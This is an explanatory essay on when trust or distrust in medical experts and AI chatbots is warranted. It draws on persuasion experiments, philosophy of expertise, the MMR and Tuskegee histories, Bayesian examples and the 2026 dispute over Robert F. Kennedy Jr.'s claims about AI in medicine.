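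GPT-4o argued against the belief in every conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human-like style. Confidence fell by 10 points (about 12%) for conspiracy theories and by 5 points (about 6%) for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference.

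In comments at the end, 45% of those who heard "expert" clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The results were much the same when the researchers left out those who suspected an AI.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. That is probably the simplest reading, though two effects of the label could have cancelled out. For example, participants might have found the AI more neutral and the expert more knowledgeable.

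The experiment also leaves the parent's case open, because everyone in it had agreed to take part and the "expert" did not work for any institution they might dislike. A parent who closes the window on seeing the agency's name never reads the argument. The dropout rates may be weak evidence of this effect, since 47.5% of people in the expert condition left before the end, compared with 42.7% in the AI condition. The main result held even when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin warns that source effects could still matter elsewhere and describes plans to test an AI presented as a source that people have little trust in.

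Ballot and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people who were closer to the parent's position. Their final sample was 554 people in the United States and Britain who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and each held a conspiracy belief about COVID-19. Two groups discussed that belief with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One group knew it was an AI, while the other thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group talked to the model about the fire service.

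Confidence in the belief fell by about 7 points in the AI group and about 13 in the group that thought it was talking to a human. It rose by just under 1 point in the control group, so a pleasant chat with an AI did not by itself lower average confidence. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their freedom and self-image. The researchers had predicted that the AI would do better than the supposed human on all of these measures.

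The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left that group more trusting. Also, neither a student nor a journalist is a health official, so the vaccine sceptics might still have preferred the AI to a CDC doctor.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from Boissin and colleagues' because people care more about the source when the subject is their own health, or because they have grown warier of AI in general. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* also found that labels made little difference, but its data come from Americans in 2024. That would fit with people having grown warier since then, although the studies differ in too many other ways to show it.

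Neutrality itself seems to matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as a mistaken belief about rent control. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

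Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less. People who read that warning wrote more and argued more. So an AI can lose some influence when people connect it with a group they oppose, but in this experiment the AI kept most of its influence. A link to a distrusted health agency might have a similar effect, though the experiment tested only party politics.

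### Which of these are good reasons to trust?

The explanation with the best experimental support is the content of the conversation. People changed their minds after hearing arguments about their own beliefs, whether they thought the arguments came from a machine or a human. Perceived neutrality also has some support, but people don't reliably see machines as more neutral. The evidence for deferred trust is thin. The evidence on conspiracy mentality is stronger, but it explains only why an official source loses its advantage.

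For trust in a chatbot to be warranted, it would have to fall if the chatbot became less accurate. Trust based on the machine heuristic would not, because an inaccurate chatbot is still a machine. Neither would trust based on patience or privacy, since a chatbot can be patient and private while getting a vaccine's side effects wrong.

Deferred trust has a similar fault. A doctor's mistakes are a reason to rely less on the doctor, but they aren't evidence of how accurate the chatbot is. One partial exception is when a parent distrusts a particular doctor because a drug company pays them. A source without such payments is better in that respect, but the parent would still need to know who pays for the chatbot and whether it gets vaccine questions right.

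Being persuaded by evidence comes closest to a good reason for believing a machine, because the evidence should get worse when the advisor does. But this only helps people who can tell good evidence from bad. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* found that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the label named a human or an AI as its source. A parent who looks up the study behind a chatbot's claim and finds that it supports the claim has a reason that would weaken if the chatbot started inventing results, unlike a parent who is simply impressed by how many facts it produced.

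## When is distrust of experts reasonable?

Someone who can't judge the evidence about a vaccine may still be able to judge the people who present it. Philosophers have proposed ways for a layperson to do this, which also help show when distrust of experts is well founded.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. The novice might be a juror listening to rival scientific witnesses, or a parent who has heard one doctor call the MMR vaccine safe and another link it to autism. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

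Novices can rarely check an expert's arguments directly, because they don't know whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But they can watch how a debate goes. If one doctor answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns, though, that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

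Agreement among experts carries weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently, since copied opinions add no evidence. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. A parent who counts doctors on each side would likewise need to know how those doctors formed their views, which is hard to find out.

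Credentials have a related weakness. Universities and professional bodies certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that established experts consider fundamental, so Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement among experts. A medical degree can help a parent tell a doctor from an impostor, but it won't reassure one who thinks the whole profession is mistaken.

An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. This tells us little directly about safety studies, and companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. Still, a gap that large is a fair reason to be sceptical of a company's study, even if nobody lied, because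 interests can also distort sincere opinions. Checking for interests doesn't help much when both experts have something to gain. It also fails when a whole field shares a bias, because the colleagues a novice might consult will share it too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Very few people can calculate the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but when the day comes, anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. A car owner who can't diagnose a fault can likewise see whether the mechanic's repair worked. Once novices have identified some experts this way, they have reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

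Vaccines are a hard case for this test. Parents can't observe the case of measles that a vaccine prevented. One family also can't tell whether a rare illness after a vaccination was a side effect or a coincidence.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves, but doubts that they can solve the problem by assessing the experts instead.

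### Can ordinary people use these tests?

Anderson (2011) is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, she argues that someone with a high-school education and web access can usually find out which scientists to trust by checking their expertise, honesty and responsibility towards other researchers, and then whether the trustworthy ones agree.

Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople to leaders of the field. A scientist with a doctorate in another subject ranks fairly low, and the word of scientists who regularly publish research in the field should count for much more. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data and quotations taken out of context. Responsible scientists share their data, submit their work to peer review and respond to criticism.

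A layperson can sometimes tell when someone hasn't answered an objection, even without understanding the subject. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from four-legged animals to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can notice that repeating the claim doesn't answer the palaeontologist.

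Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement while experts are divided, and to accept a consensus once the trustworthy experts have reached one, even if a few scientists dissent. She tested her criteria on climate change using the first few results of a Google search, mainly Wikipedia articles. These results led her to a survey in which 97% of climatologists actively publishing on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming.

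One objection is that people don't apply the criteria. Anderson herself reports that the share of Americans who thought most scientists believed in global warming fell from 65% in 2006 to 50% in 2010. She blames misleading news coverage, people's tendency to live among and talk to people who share their politics, and "cultural cognition", the tendency to judge experts partly by whether their conclusions suit one's own values.

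In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people saw a photograph and the strong academic credentials of a supposed climate author. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a trustworthy expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second did.

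People do recognise credentials, however. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise* (Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker, 2026), 498 people rated hypothetical experts on topics such as nutrition and police brutality. Long research experience, a relevant degree and recognition from other scientists raised trust most. A degree from a famous university and a large public following had much smaller effects.

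The researchers then asked 1,776 people about the author of a book on abortion. The author had either a medical degree and long research experience, or a mechanical engineering degree and less experience. Participants trusted the better-qualified author more, but whether the author shared their view of abortion mattered more than twice as much. They put more trust in an engineer who agreed with them than in an experienced medical researcher who didn't.

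Abortion is largely a moral question, so it makes some sense to care about an author's values. But sharing a reader's views doesn't give an engineer any medical knowledge. The participants also assumed, with no reason to, that authors who shared their views had spent more time studying the topic.

Another limit of Anderson's method is that it works only for people who accept Wikipedia, scientific journals and national academies as sources of information. A parent who thinks all of these protect the drug companies could follow each of her steps and still distrust every result.

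### What warranted trust in science requires

Irzik and Kurtulmus (2019), in *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, build on Goldman and Anderson to say when the public's trust in scientists is warranted. For what they call basic trust in a scientific claim, they require that:

1. The scientists believe the claim and communicate it honestly.
2. The person treats the scientists' word as a strong reason to believe it, though other evidence could outweigh it.
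3. The claim comes from reliable research.
4. The person has good reasons to think that the research is reliable and the scientists are honest.

The person's reasons can come from Anderson's criteria and don't have to involve understanding the research. Irzik and Kurtulmus also accept that people can misplace their trust without being at fault, because misleading evidence can make bad research look good.

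The controversy over the MMR vaccine in Britain shows how the reasonableness of distrusting experts can change. In 1998, the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, suggesting that the vaccine might cause a bowel disease that led to autism. A commentary in the same issue pointed out serious weaknesses. For example, developmental problems in autism tend to become noticeable at about the age when children receive the vaccine, so some will appear soon afterwards by coincidence. But Irzik and Kurtulmus think that an ordinary reader in 1998 had reason to trust Wakefield, because he was a doctor at a major teaching hospital writing in a respected medical journal.

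By 2002, parents had better information. The Medical Research Council, which funds medical research in Britain, had reviewed studies from several countries and reported in 2001 that they did not support a link. The report was written partly for the public and gave the reviewers' credentials and possible conflicts of interest. Irzik and Kurtulmus conclude that by then parents could work out whom to trust "with some effort".

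The effort may have been considerable, because news coverage was of little help to parents. Between February and mid-September 2002, the major British outlets ran 285 stories on the supposed link. About half gave Wakefield's claims and the scientific consensus equal coverage, and 32% contained only information against the vaccine.

By the end of 2010, people following the news had little excuse for relying on Wakefield. *The Lancet* had retracted his paper, and the medical regulator had found him guilty of serious professional misconduct. He had failed to tell the journal about a patent application for a new measles vaccine, or about substantial payments for research to support a lawsuit against vaccine manufacturers.

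### Weighing the risk of error

Irzik and Kurtulmus describe a stronger form, "enhanced" trust, for claims that affect public welfare. It also requires that scientists weigh the risks of error as the person would, and that the person have reason to believe they do.

Suppose a teacher has two honest and competent assistants, each of whom reports a student for cheating. The teacher worries most about accusing an innocent student. One assistant shares that worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheat. The teacher can trust both but has more reason to act on the report from the assistant who shares the worry.

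Parents and health officials may differ in the same way about the MMR vaccine. If officials wrongly announce that it causes autism, vaccination falls and measles spreads. If one parent wrongly believes this and refuses the vaccine, the child's risk is fairly small as long as nearly everyone else is vaccinated. But if the vaccine did cause autism, a parent who accepted it would be putting their own child at risk. Irzik and Kurtulmus have no data on how parents and officials weighed these errors, but they think it would not have been unreasonable for parents to withhold enhanced trust.

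Two people can agree about the evidence and still reach different decisions if they disagree about how bad each possible error would be. Suppose a parent thinks that wrongly accepting a vaccine as safe would be 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. To minimize expected harm, the parent should accept the vaccine only if at least 99% sure that it is safe. An official who thinks the first error is 9 times as bad as the second needs to be only 90% sure. If the studies make both of them 97% sure, the official will accept the vaccine and the parent won't. If further studies make them 99.5% sure, both should accept it.

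Repeating the studies' conclusions won't settle this kind of disagreement, which doesn't come from ignorance. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest forming research teams from more varied backgrounds and holding meetings where ordinary citizens question scientists about the risks. An official could also tell parents which errors the agency was trying hardest to avoid.

### Distrust that institutions have earned

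Goldenberg argues in *Public Misunderstanding of Science?* that vaccine hesitancy (delaying, doubting or refusing an available vaccine) is mainly a lack of trust, although health officials often treat it as a lack of knowledge. On her view, many hesitant people reject the values behind official advice, and officials mistake this for a failure to understand the science. In *Vaccine Hesitancy by Maya J. Goldenberg*, a review of Goldenberg's later book, de Melo-Martín (2021) explains that officials may regard a rare side effect as a reasonable risk for the population, while parents want to know whether the vaccine is safe for their own child.

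As evidence, Goldenberg points out that years of education campaigns have not substantially reduced the number of people who refuse vaccines, and that hesitant people tend to be well educated. Officials also expected attitudes to change each time new evidence discredited Wakefield, but this did not happen.

This supports her view but does not rule out ignorance as an explanation. A campaign can fail because it is badly made, and a graduate can be misinformed about vaccines. Educated vaccine sceptics also do not represent everyone who distrusts experts, since American graduates trust scientists more than people with less education do.

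Even if distrust explains hesitancy, it may not be justified. Goldenberg's *Vaccine Hesitancy* describes causes of distrust that include research scandals and discrimination in health care, but also anti-vaccine rhetoric and social media. Unlike a research scandal, which is evidence about how an institution behaves, a frightening video may be no evidence at all.

The Tuskegee syphilis study is among the clearest cases of earned distrust. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama. Its doctors misled the men about the study and withheld treatment, even after penicillin became widely available. Irzik and Kurtulmus, citing the philosophers Naomi Scheman and Heidi Grasswick, say that African Americans may therefore be justified in demanding more evidence of scientists' honesty and good will than people without that history. De Melo-Martín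 adds that the problem continues, because discrimination still affects Black Americans' health and access to care.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018), the economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated the effect of the Tuskegee study's exposure in 1972. They compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the news broke and at different distances from Tuskegee. They linked the news to greater distrust of doctors, fewer visits to them and higher mortality among older Black men. Their estimates imply that the news reduced Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. The method can't fully rule out other changes that followed the same pattern. But if the estimate is roughly right, people with good reason to distrust doctors were still seriously harmed by avoiding them.

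Scheman, in *The Epistemic Role of Trust Between Scientists and Lay Publics*, notes that people may rationally mistrust the messengers who deliver scientific findings without mistrusting science itself. She thinks scientists are therefore responsible for making sure that their institutions are trustworthy and that the public can see that they are.

Some distrust depends less on an institution's conduct. According to the essay on the politics of science in Issues in Science and Technology, the share of Republicans with a positive view of the drug industry fell from 45% in 2020 to 13% in 2023. Among Democrats, it rose during the pandemic and then returned to 23%. Both parties were judging the same companies, so politics probably explains much of the difference.

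### Distrust that shuts out correction

People can also learn to distrust experts from someone who wants to take the experts' place. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, where people don't hear other views because their sources are poorly connected, from echo chambers, where people hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen argues that outside evidence can burst a bubble but may strengthen an echo chamber.

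The leader of an online parents' group might warn that paediatricians will call the MMR vaccine safe because drug companies pay them. When a new member asks a paediatrician, who calls it safe, the member trusts the leader more because the prediction came true. But an honest paediatrician who had seen the studies would have said the same thing, so the answer doesn't support the leader's claim about payments.

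Careful reasoning may not help the member escape. Suppose the member applies Goldman's tests. The group has collected plenty of evidence about the drug companies' interests and none about its leader's. Everyone the member trusts agrees with the leader, and the group's favourite doctor has a real medical degree. As Nguyen argues, people in an echo chamber may think responsibly and still go wrong because of whom they have learned to trust.

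People have to rely on signs of expertise, and the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2021) that others have spread imitations of those signs. Someone who rejects a scientific consensus may therefore be responding sensibly to misleading evidence.

Anderson gives the example of the Oregon Petition against the scientific consensus on climate change, which shows this pollution well. The petition claimed 31,072 signers by 2008. A report distributed with it copied the format of a prestigious scientific journal and carried a fake volume number and publication date. *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found only one active researcher. But a layperson who received the petition would have seen what looked like a journal article and the support of thousands of scientists.

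Levy's explanation probably doesn't cover all denial. In Güngör and colleagues' abortion experiment, nobody had faked the signs of expertise. Each participant read about one author, whose training and experience were stated plainly, and sharing the participant's views still raised trust in the author more than good qualifications did.

### Can both accounts be right?

Goldenberg and Nguyen can both be right about the same person. A Black patient who knows about Tuskegee has a good reason to ask a clinic for more evidence of its honesty. An influencer selling an alternative treatment could use the same history to persuade the patient to ignore every doctor, even though the history doesn't support that conclusion.

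One way to tell whether distrust is well founded is to ask what would reduce it. Just as warranted trust would weaken if a source became unreliable, well-founded distrust should weaken when a source gives good evidence that it has become reliable. If the clinic published its results, let outsiders inspect its records and admitted its mistakes, a patient with well-founded distrust would have reason to distrust it less, but someone in an echo chamber might see each step as a cleverer deception.

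The two accounts disagree about the remedy. Goldenberg wants institutions to correct the faults that cause justified mistrust and to talk with people about their concerns. Nguyen thinks escaping an echo chamber may require someone to rebuild their beliefs almost from scratch, which an institution can hardly do for them by improving its conduct. The KFF poll gives some reason for hope, since far more Americans gave mixed, tentative answers about the vaccine myths than accepted all of them. KFF didn't measure whether these people were in echo chambers, but people who are unsure seem more likely to listen.

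### Carrying distrust from a company to a registry

Suppose a parent hears a vaccine manufacturer say that its MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. The parent knows that the company profits from the vaccine and that company-funded drug studies rarely reach unfavourable conclusions. The parent then hears about a study in which publicly funded researchers in another country used national health records to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no link. The parent dismisses this study too, believing that the drug companies are behind all of it.

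The parent is right to discount the company's claim. Suppose the parent initially thinks a link is as likely as not, and expects the company to deny a link 95% of the time if there is none and 90% of the time if there is one. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, so the denial raises the parent's estimate that there is no link from 50% to only about 51%. The company's interest in denying a link is a reason to discount its denial, but not a reason to believe that the link exists.

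The parent goes wrong by applying the same figures to the registry study, which would raise the estimate only to 53%. The 90% figure was based on the company's interest in selling the vaccine, and the parent has no evidence that the registry researchers share that interest. If such researchers would report no link 90% of the time when there is none and 20% of the time when there is one, the ratio is 4.5, and the parent's estimate should rise to about 83%.

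The parent might still suspect that the company had secretly influenced the researchers. If the parent thinks there is an even chance of this, and that influenced researchers would be as unreliable as the company, the ratio falls to about 1.7 and the estimate should rise to 64%. So even a parent with a strong suspicion should still give the study some weight, though less than before. Goldenberg describes a review of 20 studies by many researchers in several countries, none of which found a link between vaccines and autism. To dismiss them all, the parent would need a reason to think they shared the same fault.

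If the parent learned that the manufacturer had paid for the registry study, or had chosen which records the researchers could see, the original objection would apply to that study too and would justify distrusting it. The parent should also ask the same questions about the vaccine's critics, including Wakefield, who took money from one side of a lawsuit.

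## Can you trust an AI that learned from experts you distrust?

On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told an invited audience at a Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) summit in Washington that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny". Kennedy leads the MAHA movement, which draws much of its support from people worried about the influence of drug, food and pesticide companies. Medical experts objected that chatbots learn medicine from the same experts Kennedy wants to free patients from. If so, a parent who distrusts those experts may gain nothing by asking a chatbot instead.

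### The dispute over Kennedy's speech

Kennedy said that patients could use AI to "fact check their own medical advice", as Perrone (2026) reports in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*. Much of his case was that an AI can review a medical record that runs to a thousand pages, while a doctor with six minutes for the appointment can't. He concluded that AI could give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country", a claim that Landi (2026) and Defend Public Health's *Whopper of the Week* (2026) quote. Defend Public Health, an advocacy group, answered that patients also want someone who knows them and can help them through the health system, and that weakening their trust in doctors makes open conversation harder.

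Ezekiel Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Kennedy didn't understand how AI works. Emanuel said AI aggregates the medical literature and case studies, so "what you're actually getting is medical expertise". Robert Wachter, an expert on medical technology at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI would give patients more insight into their health. But Wachter expected it to reinforce doctors' recommendations rather than the contrarian views Kennedy often favours.

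Emily Hilliard, a spokesperson for Kennedy's department, replied that Emanuel had described only "one narrow use" of AI. Kennedy wanted people to use AI to understand and question their health data, compare it with the evidence, and make better decisions with their doctors. Some of Kennedy's own allies also objected, but because AI companies had helped pay for the summit.

Kennedy and Emanuel were partly talking about different questions. Suppose a doctor hasn't read far enough back in a patient's record to see that a new drug interacts badly with an old one. An AI that reads the whole record can give a useful warning, even if it learned about the interaction from a standard textbook. But a family's records can't show whether the MMR vaccine is safe for children in general. That answer has to come from research, and the parent distrusts the researchers.

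### Why a copy adds nothing

A parent could turn Emanuel's point into an argument for ignoring the chatbot:

1. Medical experts would call the vaccine safe almost regardless of the facts, so their word is weak evidence.
2. The chatbot learned about the vaccine from those experts.
3. Its answer therefore only repeats theirs.
4. Repeating a statement adds no evidence for it.
5. So once the parent has heard the experts, the chatbot's answer is no further reason to think the vaccine safe.

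Goldman defends the fourth step with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more when a follower agrees, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Bayes' rule shows why. Let X be the expert's statement that the vaccine is safe, and Y the chatbot's. The likelihood ratio for the two statements together is one ratio multiplied by another:

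P(X | safe) / P(X | unsafe) × P(Y | X, safe) / P(Y | X, unsafe)

The first ratio is the value of the expert's word alone. The second compares how often the chatbot agrees with the expert when the expert is right and when the expert is wrong. If the chatbot always agrees, the second ratio is 1, so its agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if the chatbot agrees 80% of the time in both cases. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector".

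Suppose the parent initially thinks the vaccine has a 50% chance of being safe, and expects the distrusted expert to call it safe 95% of the time if it is and 80% of the time if it isn't. The expert and the chatbot both say it is safe. The parent's conclusion should depend on where the chatbot got its answer.

| What the parent hears | Likelihood ratio of the latest answer | Estimate that the vaccine is safe |
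|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 50% |
| The expert says "safe" | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 | 54% |
| Then a chatbot that copies the expert agrees | 1 | 54% |
| Or a chatbot with independent evidence agrees | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 78% |
| Or a copying chatbot agrees, and the parent thinks it independent | 1, mistaken for 3 | 78% |

The parent who mistakes a copy for an independent source ends up as confident as the parent who consulted one. The first parent's confidence is unwarranted because if the expert were wrong, the chatbot would be wrong too, and the parent would still be 78% confident.

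Even if every step of the argument is true, a parent who asks the chatbot without having heard the expert should still move from 50% to 54%, because a copy is as informative as the original to someone who hasn't heard the original. The argument also doesn't show that the chatbot is wrong, because if the experts are reliable, so is a chatbot that copies them.

People can take copying between sources into account when they know about it. *Belief revision in a micro-social network* describes an experiment in which adults judged a political scenario using reports from other people. They distinguished between evidence from dependent and independent sources, although they gave all the reports much less weight than their own experience. This is harder for chatbot users, because one fluent answer may combine many sources without showing which of them copied each other.

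### When a dependent answer still counts

Coady (2007) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is "not in general true". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecaster's predictions may know no meteorology but still be good judges of forecasters. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on the forecast, a newcomer has a reason to rely on it too.

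Jennifer Lackey objects that followers are rarely blind. She distinguishes complete dependence, where a belief rests entirely on one source, from partial dependence, where it also rests on something else. For example, two specialists might read the same new book and each accept its main claim after comparing it with what they already know. A novice who hears from both specialists has more reason to believe the claim than a novice who hears from only one. Lackey adds that even someone who relies entirely on another person can do so critically, by first checking how reliable that person is.

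Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, offers a test that handles these cases and keeps most of Goldman's view. The test is whether someone who knew the first opinion could have predicted the second with certainty. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies from Beth in a logic exam:

- If Chad copies blindly, his agreement with Beth is worthless to anyone who has seen her answer.
- If he checks her work and has a 50% chance of catching any mistake, his agreement counts for something, because he might have disagreed.
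- If he only considers whether Beth is good at logic and then copies her, his good opinion of her is evidence. The copying adds nothing to it.

The parent can also ask whether the chatbot would have disagreed if the experts had been wrong. Suppose it always agrees with them when they are right but catches half of their mistakes. It is then twice as likely to agree when they are right as when they are wrong, so its agreement should raise the parent's estimate from 54% to about 70%. A chatbot can therefore learn nearly everything from the experts and still give the parent a good deal of new evidence.

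Coady's point probably helps the chatbot less. A chatbot's reliance on medical experts would count in the experts' favour if it had come from examining their record. But Perrone reports that the models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's health chatbots learn from thousands of peer-reviewed papers and professional guidelines, and incorporate feedback from doctors. That feedback can correct many errors, but not one that most doctors share, and this parent suspects an error of that kind.

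Occasional disagreement doesn't show that a chatbot is checking anything either. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He sometimes disagrees with her and is still right more often than not, but his answer adds nothing to hers. Chatbots' answers to the same question also vary, partly at random. A parent who sees a chatbot disagree with the official view can't conclude from that alone that it has found a reason to disagree.

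### What an AI can add to its sources

A good summary of many sources can be better than any one of them, though Emanuel's word "aggregates" may make it sound like copying. Barnett describes a student, Dawn, who asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. If each friend is right five times out of six and they make their mistakes independently, Dawn will be right about 93% of the time, compared with 83% for each friend. Her answer adds nothing for someone who has already heard all three, but an AI's summary can still help a parent, because no parent has read the whole medical literature.

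The gain depends on the friends making different mistakes. If all vaccine researchers share a bias, as the parent suspects, averaging their conclusions won't remove it. The AI would have to look for sources unlikely to share that bias. For example, it could compare health agencies that answer to different governments, and check what the vaccine's strongest critics have found. It should also tell the parent when several agencies rely on the same few studies.

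An AI can also separate the data from the recommendation. Britain added the chickenpox vaccine to its routine childhood schedule only in 2026, about 30 years after the United States. One of British officials' main worries was that less chickenpox among children might lead to more shingles among adults, since contact with infected children may strengthen adults' immunity. A parent who didn't know this might take the delay as a sign that officials thought the vaccine dangerous for children. An AI that gave only the local recommendation, or both countries' recommendations without the reasons, would hide this explanation.

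A chatbot can also show its reasoning. Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can be partly independent. The second source may reach the conclusion separately, such as through its own experiment, or it may test the first expert's reasons against objections the expert never considered. A chatbot could do the latter while the parent watches. It might list the best objections to a safety study, identify those it can answer with the data, and give the figures behind each reply. A written explanation doesn't always describe how the model reached its answer, but the parent, or someone the parent trusts, can still check the figures.

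AI can also find studies that experts missed. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, used AI to repeat 12 medical evidence reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews. The system finished in two days and typically found two eligible studies per review that the original reviewers had probably missed. With the updated evidence, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. The system still relied on studies by medical researchers, but it did not simply repeat the reviewers' conclusions.

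In mathematics, AI systems have gone much further and proved new theorems, so they can do more than repeat their training text. But a mathematician can check a proof without collecting any data, whereas judging a vaccine's safety requires data on what happened to the children who received it. An AI can work out by reasoning that a study was badly designed or that two studies conflict, but it can't discover side effects that nobody recorded. The detailed records it would need for a fresh analysis are often private.

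Perrone notes that in several recent studies, AI working alone made better decisions than doctors, whether or not the doctors had AI to help them. This suggests that an AI can be more accurate than individual doctors, but it doesn't show whether the AI reasoned further than its sources or, like Dawn, combined them well. These studies mostly gave the AI detailed written cases. When researchers instead watched patients use chatbots, the patients often left out information the AI needed, and the chatbots often mixed good advice with bad.

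### Can an AI be an authority in its own right?

If an AI can improve on its sources, a parent might want to treat it as an expert rather than as a way of looking up what experts think. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes sense. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) notes that standard theories don't count a machine's answer as testimony, because machines lack intentions, can't be held to norms and can't take part in trust. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for statements that a machine produces without direct human involvement and that seem humanlike to the listener. On this view, people can learn from a chatbot's statements roughly as they learn from a human speaker's, without supposing that the chatbot is a person.

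An epistemic authority is a source so much better placed than a layperson that the layperson has good reason to defer to it. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Hauswald argues that AI could qualify. AI systems may have no beliefs to pass on, but a source can be superior in other ways and can convey its results without testifying as a human does.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) disagree in *Experts or Authorities?*, arguing that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have, however accurate their predictions are. They think an AI and a person who has learned to use it well could together be an expert. For medical questions, that person would usually be a doctor. This fits Hilliard's picture of patients using AI to make decisions with their doctors, but it's little help to a parent who has stopped believing doctors.

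The parent doesn't have to settle this dispute. A thermometer understands nothing, but its reading is evidence of a fever because it would have been different without one. Whether a chatbot's answer is evidence likewise depends on whether it would have been different if the facts were different, whatever philosophers call its statements. But Ferrario and colleagues are right that someone has to notice when the instrument is failing. Most people can tell that a thermometer reading of 60°C is wrong, but a parent can't easily recognise an equally bad answer about a vaccine.

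### Depending on the developer instead

A parent who switches from the health agency to a chatbot starts to depend on the company that made it. The company chooses the text the model learns from, the people who grade its answers and the instructions it follows. It could use those choices to make the model more accurate, or to make it say what someone wants. Emanuel told Perrone that Kennedy "wants AI to mimic what he says", and the paediatrician Paul Offit has complained that the White House's AI platform, America.gov, gives false and biased information about vaccines.

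Commercial interests are another reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic sponsored the summit, along with more than a dozen other companies with business pending before the government. Sponsors paid up to $300,000, according to Perrone, and many received places on panels that included senior health officials. *RFK Jr.’s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Politico* report that sponsors would also attend a private dinner with speakers, including health department officials.

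Robert Malone, a vaccine researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called this "classic pay-to-play". He was complaining about corporate influence in general. In *The Capture of MAHA*, Malone (2026) names the two AI companies only in a long list of participants, and is angrier about health insurers and a company whose cancer test was awaiting a decision from regulators. His main objection was that the programme included hardly any of the parents, patients and independent doctors who had built the movement.

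Tony Lyons, whose organisation ran the summit, responded to such criticism by saying he was trying to build the biggest possible movement "to actually get things done". Malone acknowledges that the health department said its officials had no part in planning the event or arranging sponsorship. Glenn Cohen, a bioethics expert at Harvard Law School, told Perrone he was surprised that Kennedy, who is so suspicious of the food industry, didn't see the risk that AI companies' incentives might also diverge from the public good.

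Paying for a conference shows that AI companies want good relations with the officials who make health policy, but it isn't evidence that either company changed what its chatbot tells people about vaccines. A parent who trusts the health agency less because drug companies court it should apply the same standard to an AI company that courts the health secretary.

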